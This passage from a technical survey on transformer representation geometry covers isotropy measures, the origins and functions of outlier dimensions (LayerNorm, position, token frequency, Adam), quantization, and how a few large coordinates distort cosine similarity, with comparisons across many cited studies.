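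A second dispute affects the earlier claim that vocabulary embeddings are a shifted ball. Biś and colleagues reported that subtracting the mean makes the embeddings nearly isotropic. Rudman and colleagues object that this evidence relied on the partition score, which they say is close to 1 for any centered data. Their objection is too broad, since the score fell for a centered but stretched cloud in their own third test, but it holds for short vectors. For centered vectors about 3 units long in 768 dimensions, a direction with ten times the average variance would lower the score only to about 0.95. Biś and colleagues therefore established that the embeddings are shifted, but not that the centered cloud is round.

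Measures can also rank the same models in opposite orders. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* applied four of them to the output embeddings of small models that the researchers trained themselves:

| Parameters | Effective rank (share of maximum) | Average cosine | Partition score | "IsoScore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 49% | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 28M | 74% | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
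| 75M | 85% | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The larger models are more isotropic by the first two measures and less isotropic by the other two. Effective rank is high in the largest model, despite that model's offset, because the measure uses unsquared singular values. If one direction out of 768 held 66% of the total squared length and the others shared the rest equally, the effective rank would still be 88% of its maximum. The paper defines the "IsoScore" in the last column by a different formula, the entropy of the variance shares divided by $\log d$, which gives 0.10 instead of 0.02 for cloud B.

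An isotropic cloud can contain well-defined clusters. For example, eight tight clusters at the corners of a cube have an IsoScore of 1. This contradicts Mickus and colleagues' general claim that the two properties are incompatible. When they optimized embeddings for four classification tasks, the clusters sharpened as IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. The two properties do conflict when there are few classes, because $K$ tight clusters can vary in at most $K-1$ directions. With two such clusters in hundreds of dimensions, the score must be close to zero.

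### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the common offset compared with the spread? | Offset ratio $\gamma$ | Spike tokens inflate the spread |
| How similar will two random vectors look to cosine? | Average cosine | Says nothing about the variance |
| Does the softmax denominator depend on the hidden state's direction? | Partition score | Changes with the scale of the vectors |
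| Does one direction dominate the variance? | PC1's share after centering | Compute it with and without the first position |
| How many directions carry most of the variance? | Participation ratio, or IsoScore across different widths | Too low in small samples |
| Do many weaker directions remain beside a strong one? | Effective rank | Papers differ on centering and squaring |
| How many coordinates describe a point's position locally? | Intrinsic dimension | Noise raises the estimate |
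| Is a particular coordinate unusually large? | Mean and variance of each coordinate | Measures that ignore rotation cannot answer this |
| Do a few tokens account for the result? | Any covariance measure, with and without the longest vectors | The first position may not be the only spike token |

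## Outlier dimensions: their origin and what they encode

A few coordinates of a transformer's hidden states are far larger than the rest on nearly every token. These outlier dimensions are puzzling because the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, so none should stand out. They also matter more than other coordinates. Setting two outlier dimensions among BERT-base's 768 coordinates to zero throughout the network ruins its performance, while doing the same to two random coordinates has almost no effect.

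### Two definitions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outliers in a model's parameters. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm. They called a coordinate an outlier if its LayerNorm gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates.

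In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked at the hidden states instead. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. They chose the layer and position thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier dimension. Even models with 13 billion parameters had at most seven.

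LLM.int8() is a method for storing models mostly as 8-bit numbers. The usual 8-bit method spaces 255 values evenly between plus and minus the largest number present. If that number is 60, they are 0.47 apart, and anything smaller in magnitude than 0.24 rounds to zero. LLM.int8() instead keeps the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the rest in 8. For a 13-billion-parameter model, plain 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() left it at 12.45.

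As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose quickly from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%. The rise was gradual when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity, so the spread of outliers may depend more on how well a model predicts text than on its size.

### Overlap with massive activations

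The 6% rule usually separates outlier dimensions from massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a coordinate must be large at about 123 positions to count as an outlier dimension, so extreme values on the opening token and a few punctuation marks are not enough. This is consistent with Sun, Chen and colleagues' finding that the two do not overlap in LLaMA2.

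Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinates 1806 and 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B exceed 1,000 on the first token, and that coordinate 1423 is also consistently large on most other tokens. Coordinate 1423 is therefore both an outlier dimension and a site of massive activations. In GPT-OSS, they found outlier dimensions without massive activations.

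BERT's outlier coordinates are large on nearly all tokens, which makes them outlier dimensions by the usual definition. But Qiu and colleagues regard them as largely equivalent to massive activations because they are linked to attention on special tokens.

### Why no coordinate should stand out

Suppose that we rotate the residual stream, so that every hidden state $h$ becomes $Rh$. A block reads the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes to it through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. If we also replace these with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $RW_{\text{out}}$, each block receives

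$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h,$$

exactly as before, and the model makes the same predictions. RMSNorm does not prevent this. Rotation preserves the length of $h$, and one can fold the gains into $W_{\text{in}}$ beforehand.

If training were equally likely to produce any of these equivalent models, a strong feature would point in a random direction. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would add about $100/\sqrt{1280} \approx 2.8$ to each coordinate, rather than 100 to a single coordinate.

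An explanation of outlier dimensions therefore has to show both why one direction becomes so strong and why it lies along a coordinate axis. Most proposed causes explain only one of the two.

### Normalization, position and token frequency

Kovaleva and colleagues traced BERT's outliers to large LayerNorm gains and biases. When they pretrained a smaller BERT, these parameters began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, around the time perplexity began to fall. But large gains cannot explain outliers in every model. In the pre-norm models that Qiu and colleagues trained, the gain on the outlier dimension was unusually small, as low as 0.004 when most gains were close to 1. Another part of the network had created the outlier, and the gain suppressed it.

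Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, proposed that outlier dimensions originate in position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in BERT. In their copy of BERT-base, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of 3.7 million hidden states. The embedding of the first position also had its smallest value at that coordinate. Copies of BERT-base from different sources have outliers at different coordinates.

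They then trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state, and the outliers contributed heavily to its predictions. This is weak evidence, because they measured contribution as the size of the weight times the value. A coordinate with a huge constant value would score highly without containing any information about position.

Luo and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa with and without position embeddings, and only the model with position embeddings developed outliers. However, the other model had no information about word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3, so it may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little. Llama models develop outlier dimensions without a table of position embeddings, so such a table is not necessary.

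The third candidate is the skewed distribution of word frequencies. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of BERT's outlier coordinates correlated with how often the token appeared in the training data, and that this correlation was far stronger than for random coordinates. It peaked in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for coordinate 308.

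To test for a causal link, they pretrained three versions of a smaller BERT on altered text. The first had a separator token after every sentence. The second had one only every 256 tokens, which cut the number of separators roughly tenfold. The third kept all the separators but replaced many common tokens with rare ones. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

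| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Fewer separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Common tokens replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Replacing common tokens nearly eliminated the damage from removing an outlier, as the frequency account predicts. The replacement also garbled the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker model may explain part of the result. In the second row, removing a very frequent token increased the damage from removing the worst outlier, which is hard to reconcile with the frequency account.

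Evidence from other kinds of data is also mixed. They found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, which they attribute to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But a vision transformer had them, and disabling two coordinates cut its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. That model reads image patches, which do not come from a vocabulary, so skewed word frequencies cannot be the only cause.

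### How Adam singles out the axes

None of these accounts explains why a strong direction should lie along an axis. In *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated this in a language model with 200 million parameters. They measured how unevenly a token's $d$ coordinates $x_i$ share its length, using kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-m)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2\right)^2},$$

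where $m$ is the average of the coordinates. If features point in random directions, the coordinates resemble draws from a Gaussian and the kurtosis is 3. One coordinate 20 times the typical size, among 1,000, raises it to about 83.

The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a series of experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates left the outliers in place, although this operation is unaffected by rotation.
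- Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need its outliers on particular axes to limit rounding errors.
- Training with one fixed rotation between the residual stream and all the blocks lowered the stream's kurtosis to 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used.
- Training with a different rotation for each connection to the stream almost eliminated the outliers.

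Both models trained with rotations performed as well as the original. The outliers evidently form along the axes of the weight matrices and become large only when many layers share those axes.

Adam was the remaining candidate cause, because it scales each weight's step separately. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), Adam's first step changes both weights by the full learning rate, so it points 45 degrees from the first axis. If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (1.005, 0), and Adam changes only the first weight, moving straight along the gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas SGD takes the same step in both.

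Elhage, Lasenby and Olah only tentatively attributed the residual stream's preferred coordinates to Adam. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the idea in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. When the model was trained with SGD instead of Adam, its residual stream had no preferred coordinates. *S2D* (2026) cites further work in which making Adam less adaptive reduced outliers. Together these results are good evidence that Adam aligns strong directions with coordinate axes, but they do not fully explain why only a few coordinates grow so large.

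### Pretraining without outlier dimensions

If Adam's dependence on coordinates causes outliers, a different optimizer should prevent them in larger models too. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with orthogonal matrices so that Adam's rescaling no longer follows the model's own axes. They report that combining OrthoAdam with a change to the attention softmax reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states from 1,657 to 3.1. It also reduced the perplexity increase caused by simple 4-bit rounding of the weights from 3,565 to 0.3.

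In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using three changes. They used Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole; they gave RMSNorm a single gain; and they added a learned matrix after the input embeddings to spread large values across coordinates. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. After 4-bit rounding, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. Park and colleagues reported a training overhead of 2%.

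The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a comparison of 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, in which Muon alone left substantial outliers but the full recipe removed them. Earlier, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a single gain does not remove outliers under Adam. The optimizer and the gains may therefore separately lead training to favor particular coordinates.

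Changing the optimizer after pretraining has much less effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. We would expect this if outliers form early and then persist.

Architecture also affects outliers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that a redesigned transformer trained on 420 billion tokens had kurtosis orders of magnitude lower than a Llama baseline.

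Massive activations also raise kurtosis, so a fall in these figures does not show which distortion has gone. Low kurtosis does not mean that the hidden states are isotropic, either. In the experiment with a single shared rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of 3 although the same strong directions were still there, spread across many coordinates. Spreading them out helps with rounding, because rounding acts on individual coordinates. Testing whether the new recipe removes the anisotropy itself would require comparing PC1's share of the variance, or the offset ratio $\gamma$, with and without the recipe.

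### Outliers that control the scale of other coordinates

Qiu and colleagues argue that training produces outliers because one large coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others. Suppose that 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and one has a value of 200. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by 3.3, which leaves the ordinary ones at about 0.3. A gain of 0.005 on the outlier, close to what they measured, then reduces it to 0.3 as well, so the outlier rescales the other coordinates while adding little to the output itself.

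The tests of this account used models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. All the models below used gated attention, a modification that limits massive activations.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Cap activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Cap activations at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Replace RMSNorm with a function of each coordinate separately | 32 | 2.041 |
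| Add a learned scale before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Add a learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The learned scale and gate give the network other ways to adjust the size of its activations. Adding either one shrank the outliers and slightly improved the loss, even though the optimizer was still Adam. This supports the idea that outliers serve a function that other components can take over.

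The evidence that this rescaling is essential is weaker. Capping activations at 10 removed the outliers almost entirely and raised the loss by only 0.003. Without gated attention, capping activations at 100 made training diverge, but that cap also removed massive activations. Replacing RMSNorm did much more damage, but it changes far more than the outliers. Qiu and colleagues leave open why training benefits from the rescaling.

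### Disabling 48 parameters

Outlier dimensions first drew attention because removing them badly hurt model performance. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and then set the LayerNorm gain and bias of coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in all 12 layers. This disabled 48 parameters out of 110 million. Accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 84.1%. Disabling random pairs of other coordinates changed it by 0.3 points on average. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Guessing would give about 33%.

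Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's two outlier dimensions raised its language-modeling loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling the model's 24 largest LayerNorm biases and the matching gains raised it only to 3.42, so the size of the parameters does not fully explain the damage. The harm builds up across layers, since disabling the outliers only in the last layer had little effect.

Larger models are also sensitive to losing their outlier dimensions. When Dettmers and colleagues set these dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, whereas removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. Zeroing the outliers also lowered the largest attention weight from about 40% to 20% on average, which suggests that attention accounts for part of the damage. Similarly, Puccetti and colleagues found that zeroing the outliers in BERT removed the strong attention to special tokens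 and punctuation.

The timing of the ablation changes the result. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, accuracy on MNLI fell by only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning evidently adapted the rest of the network to work without them, so the two coordinates held no knowledge that was unavailable elsewhere.

Setting a coordinate to zero can also remove a constant bias that the network relies on. If a coordinate is always close to 10, its product with the fixed weights of the next matrix is nearly the same for every token, so it acts as a bias. Setting the coordinate to zero removes that bias even if the coordinate carried no information about the text. Replacing it with its average value would keep the bias and remove only the variation between tokens. Without that control, these ablations show that the network depends on its outliers, but not that the outliers encode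 information.

### Task labels in a single coordinate

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, looked more directly for information in outlier dimensions. They defined an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average. A coordinate equal to 100 on every token has zero variance, so it fails this definition even though it easily meets Dettmers and colleagues' criterion, which is based on size.

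They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks that each have two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then took the coordinate with the highest variance and chose the single cutoff that worked best on the training data, giving values above it one label and values below it the other. The table shows average scores over the five tasks.

| Model | Full model | One coordinate |
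|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |

Using only the highest-variance coordinate almost matched the full model's score in GPT-2, but not in BERT or RoBERTa. Other high-variance coordinates could still do well in BERT. On a question-answering task, its score was 22% below the full model's with only the highest-variance coordinate, but just 0.6% below with only the fifth-highest. In general, coordinates with higher variance separated the labels better.

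This shows what the coordinate encodes after fine-tuning, which may differ from what it encoded before. Fine-tuning on two labels tends to move the sentence representations into two groups, and any coordinate in which the groups lie far apart will then separate them. That separation also raises the coordinate's variance, which could account for much of the correlation. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's top three outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, but they applied the cutoff rule only to fine-tuned models. Applying it to the pretrained models would show how much of the label information was present before fine-tuning.

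### A constant push toward frequent tokens

The clearest account of what outlier dimensions do in pretrained language models concerns the last layer. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) had eight models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers in its last layer, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

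They then set either the outlier dimensions or all the other coordinates to zero. The last two columns below show how many different tokens each model predicted over the 50,000 passages.

| Model | Accuracy (%), full | Without outliers | Only outliers | Different tokens, full | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
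| Llama-8B | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| StableLM-12B | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| Gemma-9B | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages and used only 195 different tokens. The outliers therefore pushed the model toward common words.

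The arithmetic of the output layer shows how. The logit $e_i \cdot h$ of token $i$ splits into a part from the set $O$ of outlier dimensions and a part from the rest:

$$l_i = \sum_{k\in O} e_{ik}h_k + \sum_{k\notin O} e_{ik}h_k .$$

If an outlier coordinate $h_k$ stays nearly constant, it acts like a bias, adding a roughly fixed amount to each token's logit. This amount depends on the token's output vector and tends to be larger for frequent tokens.

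Macocco and colleagues checked whether the outlier dimensions push less toward frequent words when the model predicts a rarer one. In contexts where Pythia-12B predicted "States", correctly or not, these dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when it predicted "the". A logit advantage of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 150. The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates favored it even more strongly. The outlier dimensions thus favor frequent words by default, and the rest of the hidden state overrides them when the context requires a different word.

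BERT appears to do the opposite. Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicted more frequent tokens after they disabled its outliers. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers in every layer, which also disrupts attention, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last hidden state.

The default is not universal either. In Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the logits of the tokens they favored nearly canceled out. Removing the outliers from StableLM-12B greatly reduced its accuracy but made its predictions less varied, so they must have a different function in that model.

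### A useful default or an artifact of training

The position of an outlier looks like an artifact. Luo and colleagues found the outlier at a different coordinate when they trained RoBERTa again, and the models with a different rotation for each connection performed just as well with hardly any outliers. But these results concern only whether outliers align with a coordinate axis. A strong direction with the same function could remain, spread over many coordinates, and examining coordinates one at a time would not reveal it.

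A default preference for frequent tokens is useful because "the" and "a" alone account for 7.5% of the correct answers in Macocco and colleagues' data. Many current models have no separate bias in their output layer, and a large constant coordinate can serve as one.

The training history of Pythia-12B suggests that its outlier dimensions appeared before they had a function. After 500 steps the model already overpredicted common words, although it had only one outlier dimension and removing it made no difference. By step 4,000 it had 38, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop grew to 3.3 points by step 16,000 and 5.4 by step 64,000. Only 11 of the 38 early outliers were still outliers at the end of training. The optimizer may produce large coordinates as a side effect, and the model may later learn to use some of them. This is only one model, however, and early in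 training it may have relied on other coordinates as well as the outliers.

One could test this on models trained without outlier dimensions. The constant part of a token's logit is $e_i \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the last hidden states. If this quantity is still higher for frequent tokens in Park and colleagues' model, their training recipe has removed the large coordinates but not the default preference for frequent tokens.

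## How a few dimensions dominate cosine similarity

Outlier dimensions distort comparisons between hidden states. Each term of a dot product multiplies two values from the same coordinate, so a coordinate that is 100 times larger than the others in both vectors contributes a term 10,000 times larger. Timkey and van Schijndel found layers in which one of the 768 coordinates almost entirely determines cosine similarity.

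### Splitting a cosine by coordinate

Coordinate $i$ contributes

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

to the cosine of $u$ and $v$, and the contributions of all the coordinates add up to the cosine itself. Take $a = (6, 2, 3)$ and $b = (6, -2, -3)$, which both have length 7. The contributions are 36/49, −4/49 and −9/49, for a cosine of 23/49, or 0.47. The two vectors are exact opposites in their last two coordinates, but the first makes them look fairly similar.

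Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, at every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for 0.13% of the average cosine. A single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of it in XLNet's layer 11 and 76% in GPT-2's last layer. The static embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe had no dominant coordinate.

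### Constant and varying coordinates

A large coordinate with the same value on every token raises all the cosines. If the vectors have similar lengths, it leaves the ranking of pairs by similarity unchanged. A large coordinate that varies can change the ranking. For example, $c = (-6, 2, 3)$ matches $a$ exactly in the last two coordinates, but their cosine is −0.47, so cosine ranks $b$ as much closer to $a$ than $c$ is.

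Average contributions capture only the first effect. Suppose that a coordinate has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that two tokens are independent. The product of their values then has

$$\text{mean } m^2, \qquad \text{variance } 2m^2s^2 + s^4 .$$

A coordinate centered on zero, like the wide one in cloud B, contributes nothing on average, however widely it varies. The variance formula also shows that distance from zero amplifies small fluctuations. With $s = 1$, the variance of the contribution is 1 when the mean is zero and 201 when the mean is 10.

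To measure the second effect, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates with the largest average contributions and recomputed the cosines for the same pairs. They calculated $r^2$, the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain. A value near 1 means the removed coordinates hardly affected which pairs looked similar.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Top coordinate's share | Top three's share | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
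|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
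| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

A coordinate can supply much of the average cosine without much affecting which pairs are more similar than others. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate supplies 76% of the average cosine, but $r^2$ between the similarities computed with and without it is still 0.819, so it mostly raises all the similarities together. The next two coordinates supply only 21% between them, yet removing them as well cuts $r^2$ to 0.232. In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate both raises the average and strongly affects the differences between pairs.

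The $r^2$ values for XLNet and RoBERTa are less certain than the others. The paper also reports this test for Euclidean distance, and its cosine and Euclidean tables give identical figures for these two models at all 13 layers, which suggests a copying error. The 0.028 may therefore describe Euclidean distance. Either way, XLNet's top coordinate must vary a good deal. Its mean in the last layer is 180, while the other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.77, so if it were always 180, the average cosine would be about 0.99 rather than 0.88.

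Some of the variation may come from a few unusual tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine above 0.99 with one another, while other tokens averaged 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. The texts were 128 tokens long, so about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) explains similar figures in vision models with a short proof that the directions of two vectors converge as a coordinate they share grows.

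### Similarity and behavior

It would be reasonable for cosine similarity to depend on one coordinate if the model's predictions depended on it too. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether they did by setting single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measuring the change in predicted probabilities with KL divergence. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had very little effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

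XLNet's output layer must give its huge coordinate either tiny weights or nearly equal weights for every token. Equal weights add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. Macocco and colleagues removed the outlier dimensions from the last layer of other models and found that those models do use them. A coordinate's share of the cosine is therefore a poor guide to how much a model uses it.

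### Standardization and rank correlation

*Standardization* puts every coordinate on the same scale. It subtracts the coordinate's mean over a large sample of tokens and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

With a fourth vector, $(-6, -2, -3)$, added to the three above, the coordinates have means of zero and standard deviations of 6, 2 and 3. Standardizing them turns $a$, $b$ and $c$ into (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1). The cosine of $a$ and $b$ falls from 0.47 to −0.33, and the cosine of $a$ and $c$ rises from −0.47 to 0.33, so $c$, which matches $a$ in two of three coordinates, is now closer to $a$ than $b$ is. Subtracting the mean alone would not have changed the cosines here.

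*Rank correlation* replaces each value in a vector with its rank among that vector's coordinates and then correlates the ranks, so it needs no sample of other tokens. A value of 180 among values near 1 gets the top rank. The outlier still takes the top or bottom rank in most vectors, but it is only one of 768 ranks and so has little effect on the correlation.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared these corrections on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the models' similarity scores with the human ratings.

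| Correction | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Standardization | Best overall; improved every layer except BERT's early ones |
| Subtracting the mean only | Large gains in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Subtracting the mean and removing seven principal components | Generally effective, but poor in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Rank correlation | Improved every layer of every model, often by less than standardization |

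Subtracting the mean is sometimes not enough because it removes the $2m^2s^2$ term from the variance formula but leaves $s^4$. This remaining term is large for the outlier dimensions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, which have exceptionally high variance.

With raw cosine, agreement with the ratings dropped in the final layers, which earlier researchers took as a sign that those layers specialize in prediction and lose general word meaning. After standardization, the later layers did as well as the middle ones or better, so they had kept the information, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the raw cosine.

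Brzozowski and Chung (2026) object in *Ablating Archetypes* that dividing by each coordinate's standard deviation treats an arbitrary set of axes as special. The axes are arbitrary in theory, but models trained with Adam tend to have their strongest directions along them, and standardization suits that case. It does not correct a strong direction spread over many coordinates, as whitening can, and it magnifies noise in coordinates that barely vary.

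### Which of Ethayarajh's conclusions change

Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer. The average then never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, and it varied much less across layers. The conclusion that upper layers are more anisotropic therefore depends on a few coordinates.

The same is true of the conclusion that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific. Without the five coordinates, a word's vectors in different contexts were clearly more alike than the vectors of random words, at every layer. Ethayarajh had also found that words in the same sentence grow less similar in BERT's upper layers, but in the repeated test their similarity rose steadily with depth.

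The raw measurements are correct, since random hidden states in these models do have high cos
similarity. Some common offset remains after the few dominant coordinates are removed, so those coordinates account for most of the average cosine but not all of it.

### Comparing sentences

A single coordinate can also dominate the cosine similarity between sentence vectors. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) averaged each sentence's hidden states in layer 8 of the multilingual model XLM-R. Random pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of it. Removing that coordinate made the correct translation of a sentence easier to distinguish from the other candidates.

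*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets to test when the choice of measure matters. In nine of the models, one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. For these models, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with the correct answers, and a rank-based measure accounted for nearly all of that gain. For the other ten, which included most of the models trained to produce sentence embeddings, no alternative helped by a useful margin.

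Across the 19 models, the gain correlated with the top coordinate's share of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95. The linear correlation with the average cosine was lower, at 0.69, though one extreme model, GPT-2, accounts for part of the difference. This difference is consistent with the fact that raising all the cosines changes a ranking only if it also reorders them.

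Parupudi then removed the top ten principal components. In the nine affected models, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the other models, removing the top components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so the correction can discard useful information in models that don't need it.

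### Comparing layers

Newer models still have very large coordinates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a few in every transformer it examined, at 10 to 100 times the median size. They especially distort cosine similarity between a token's hidden states before and after a layer, because the residual stream carries large values forward, so both vectors contain them.

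*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies reasoning layers as idle if their cosine with the adjacent layer exceeds 0.95. But an update at right angles to the hidden state can be a third as long as that state and still leave a cosine of 0.95. If outlier dimensions account for 90% of the state's squared length, the other coordinates together have only 0.32 times its total length, so a layer could add such an update as long as all of them combined and still count as idle.

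*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) checked such scores by removing layers one at a time. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo looked unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Outlier dimensions are not necessarily the cause of this mismatch, since later layers can amplify a small but important change.

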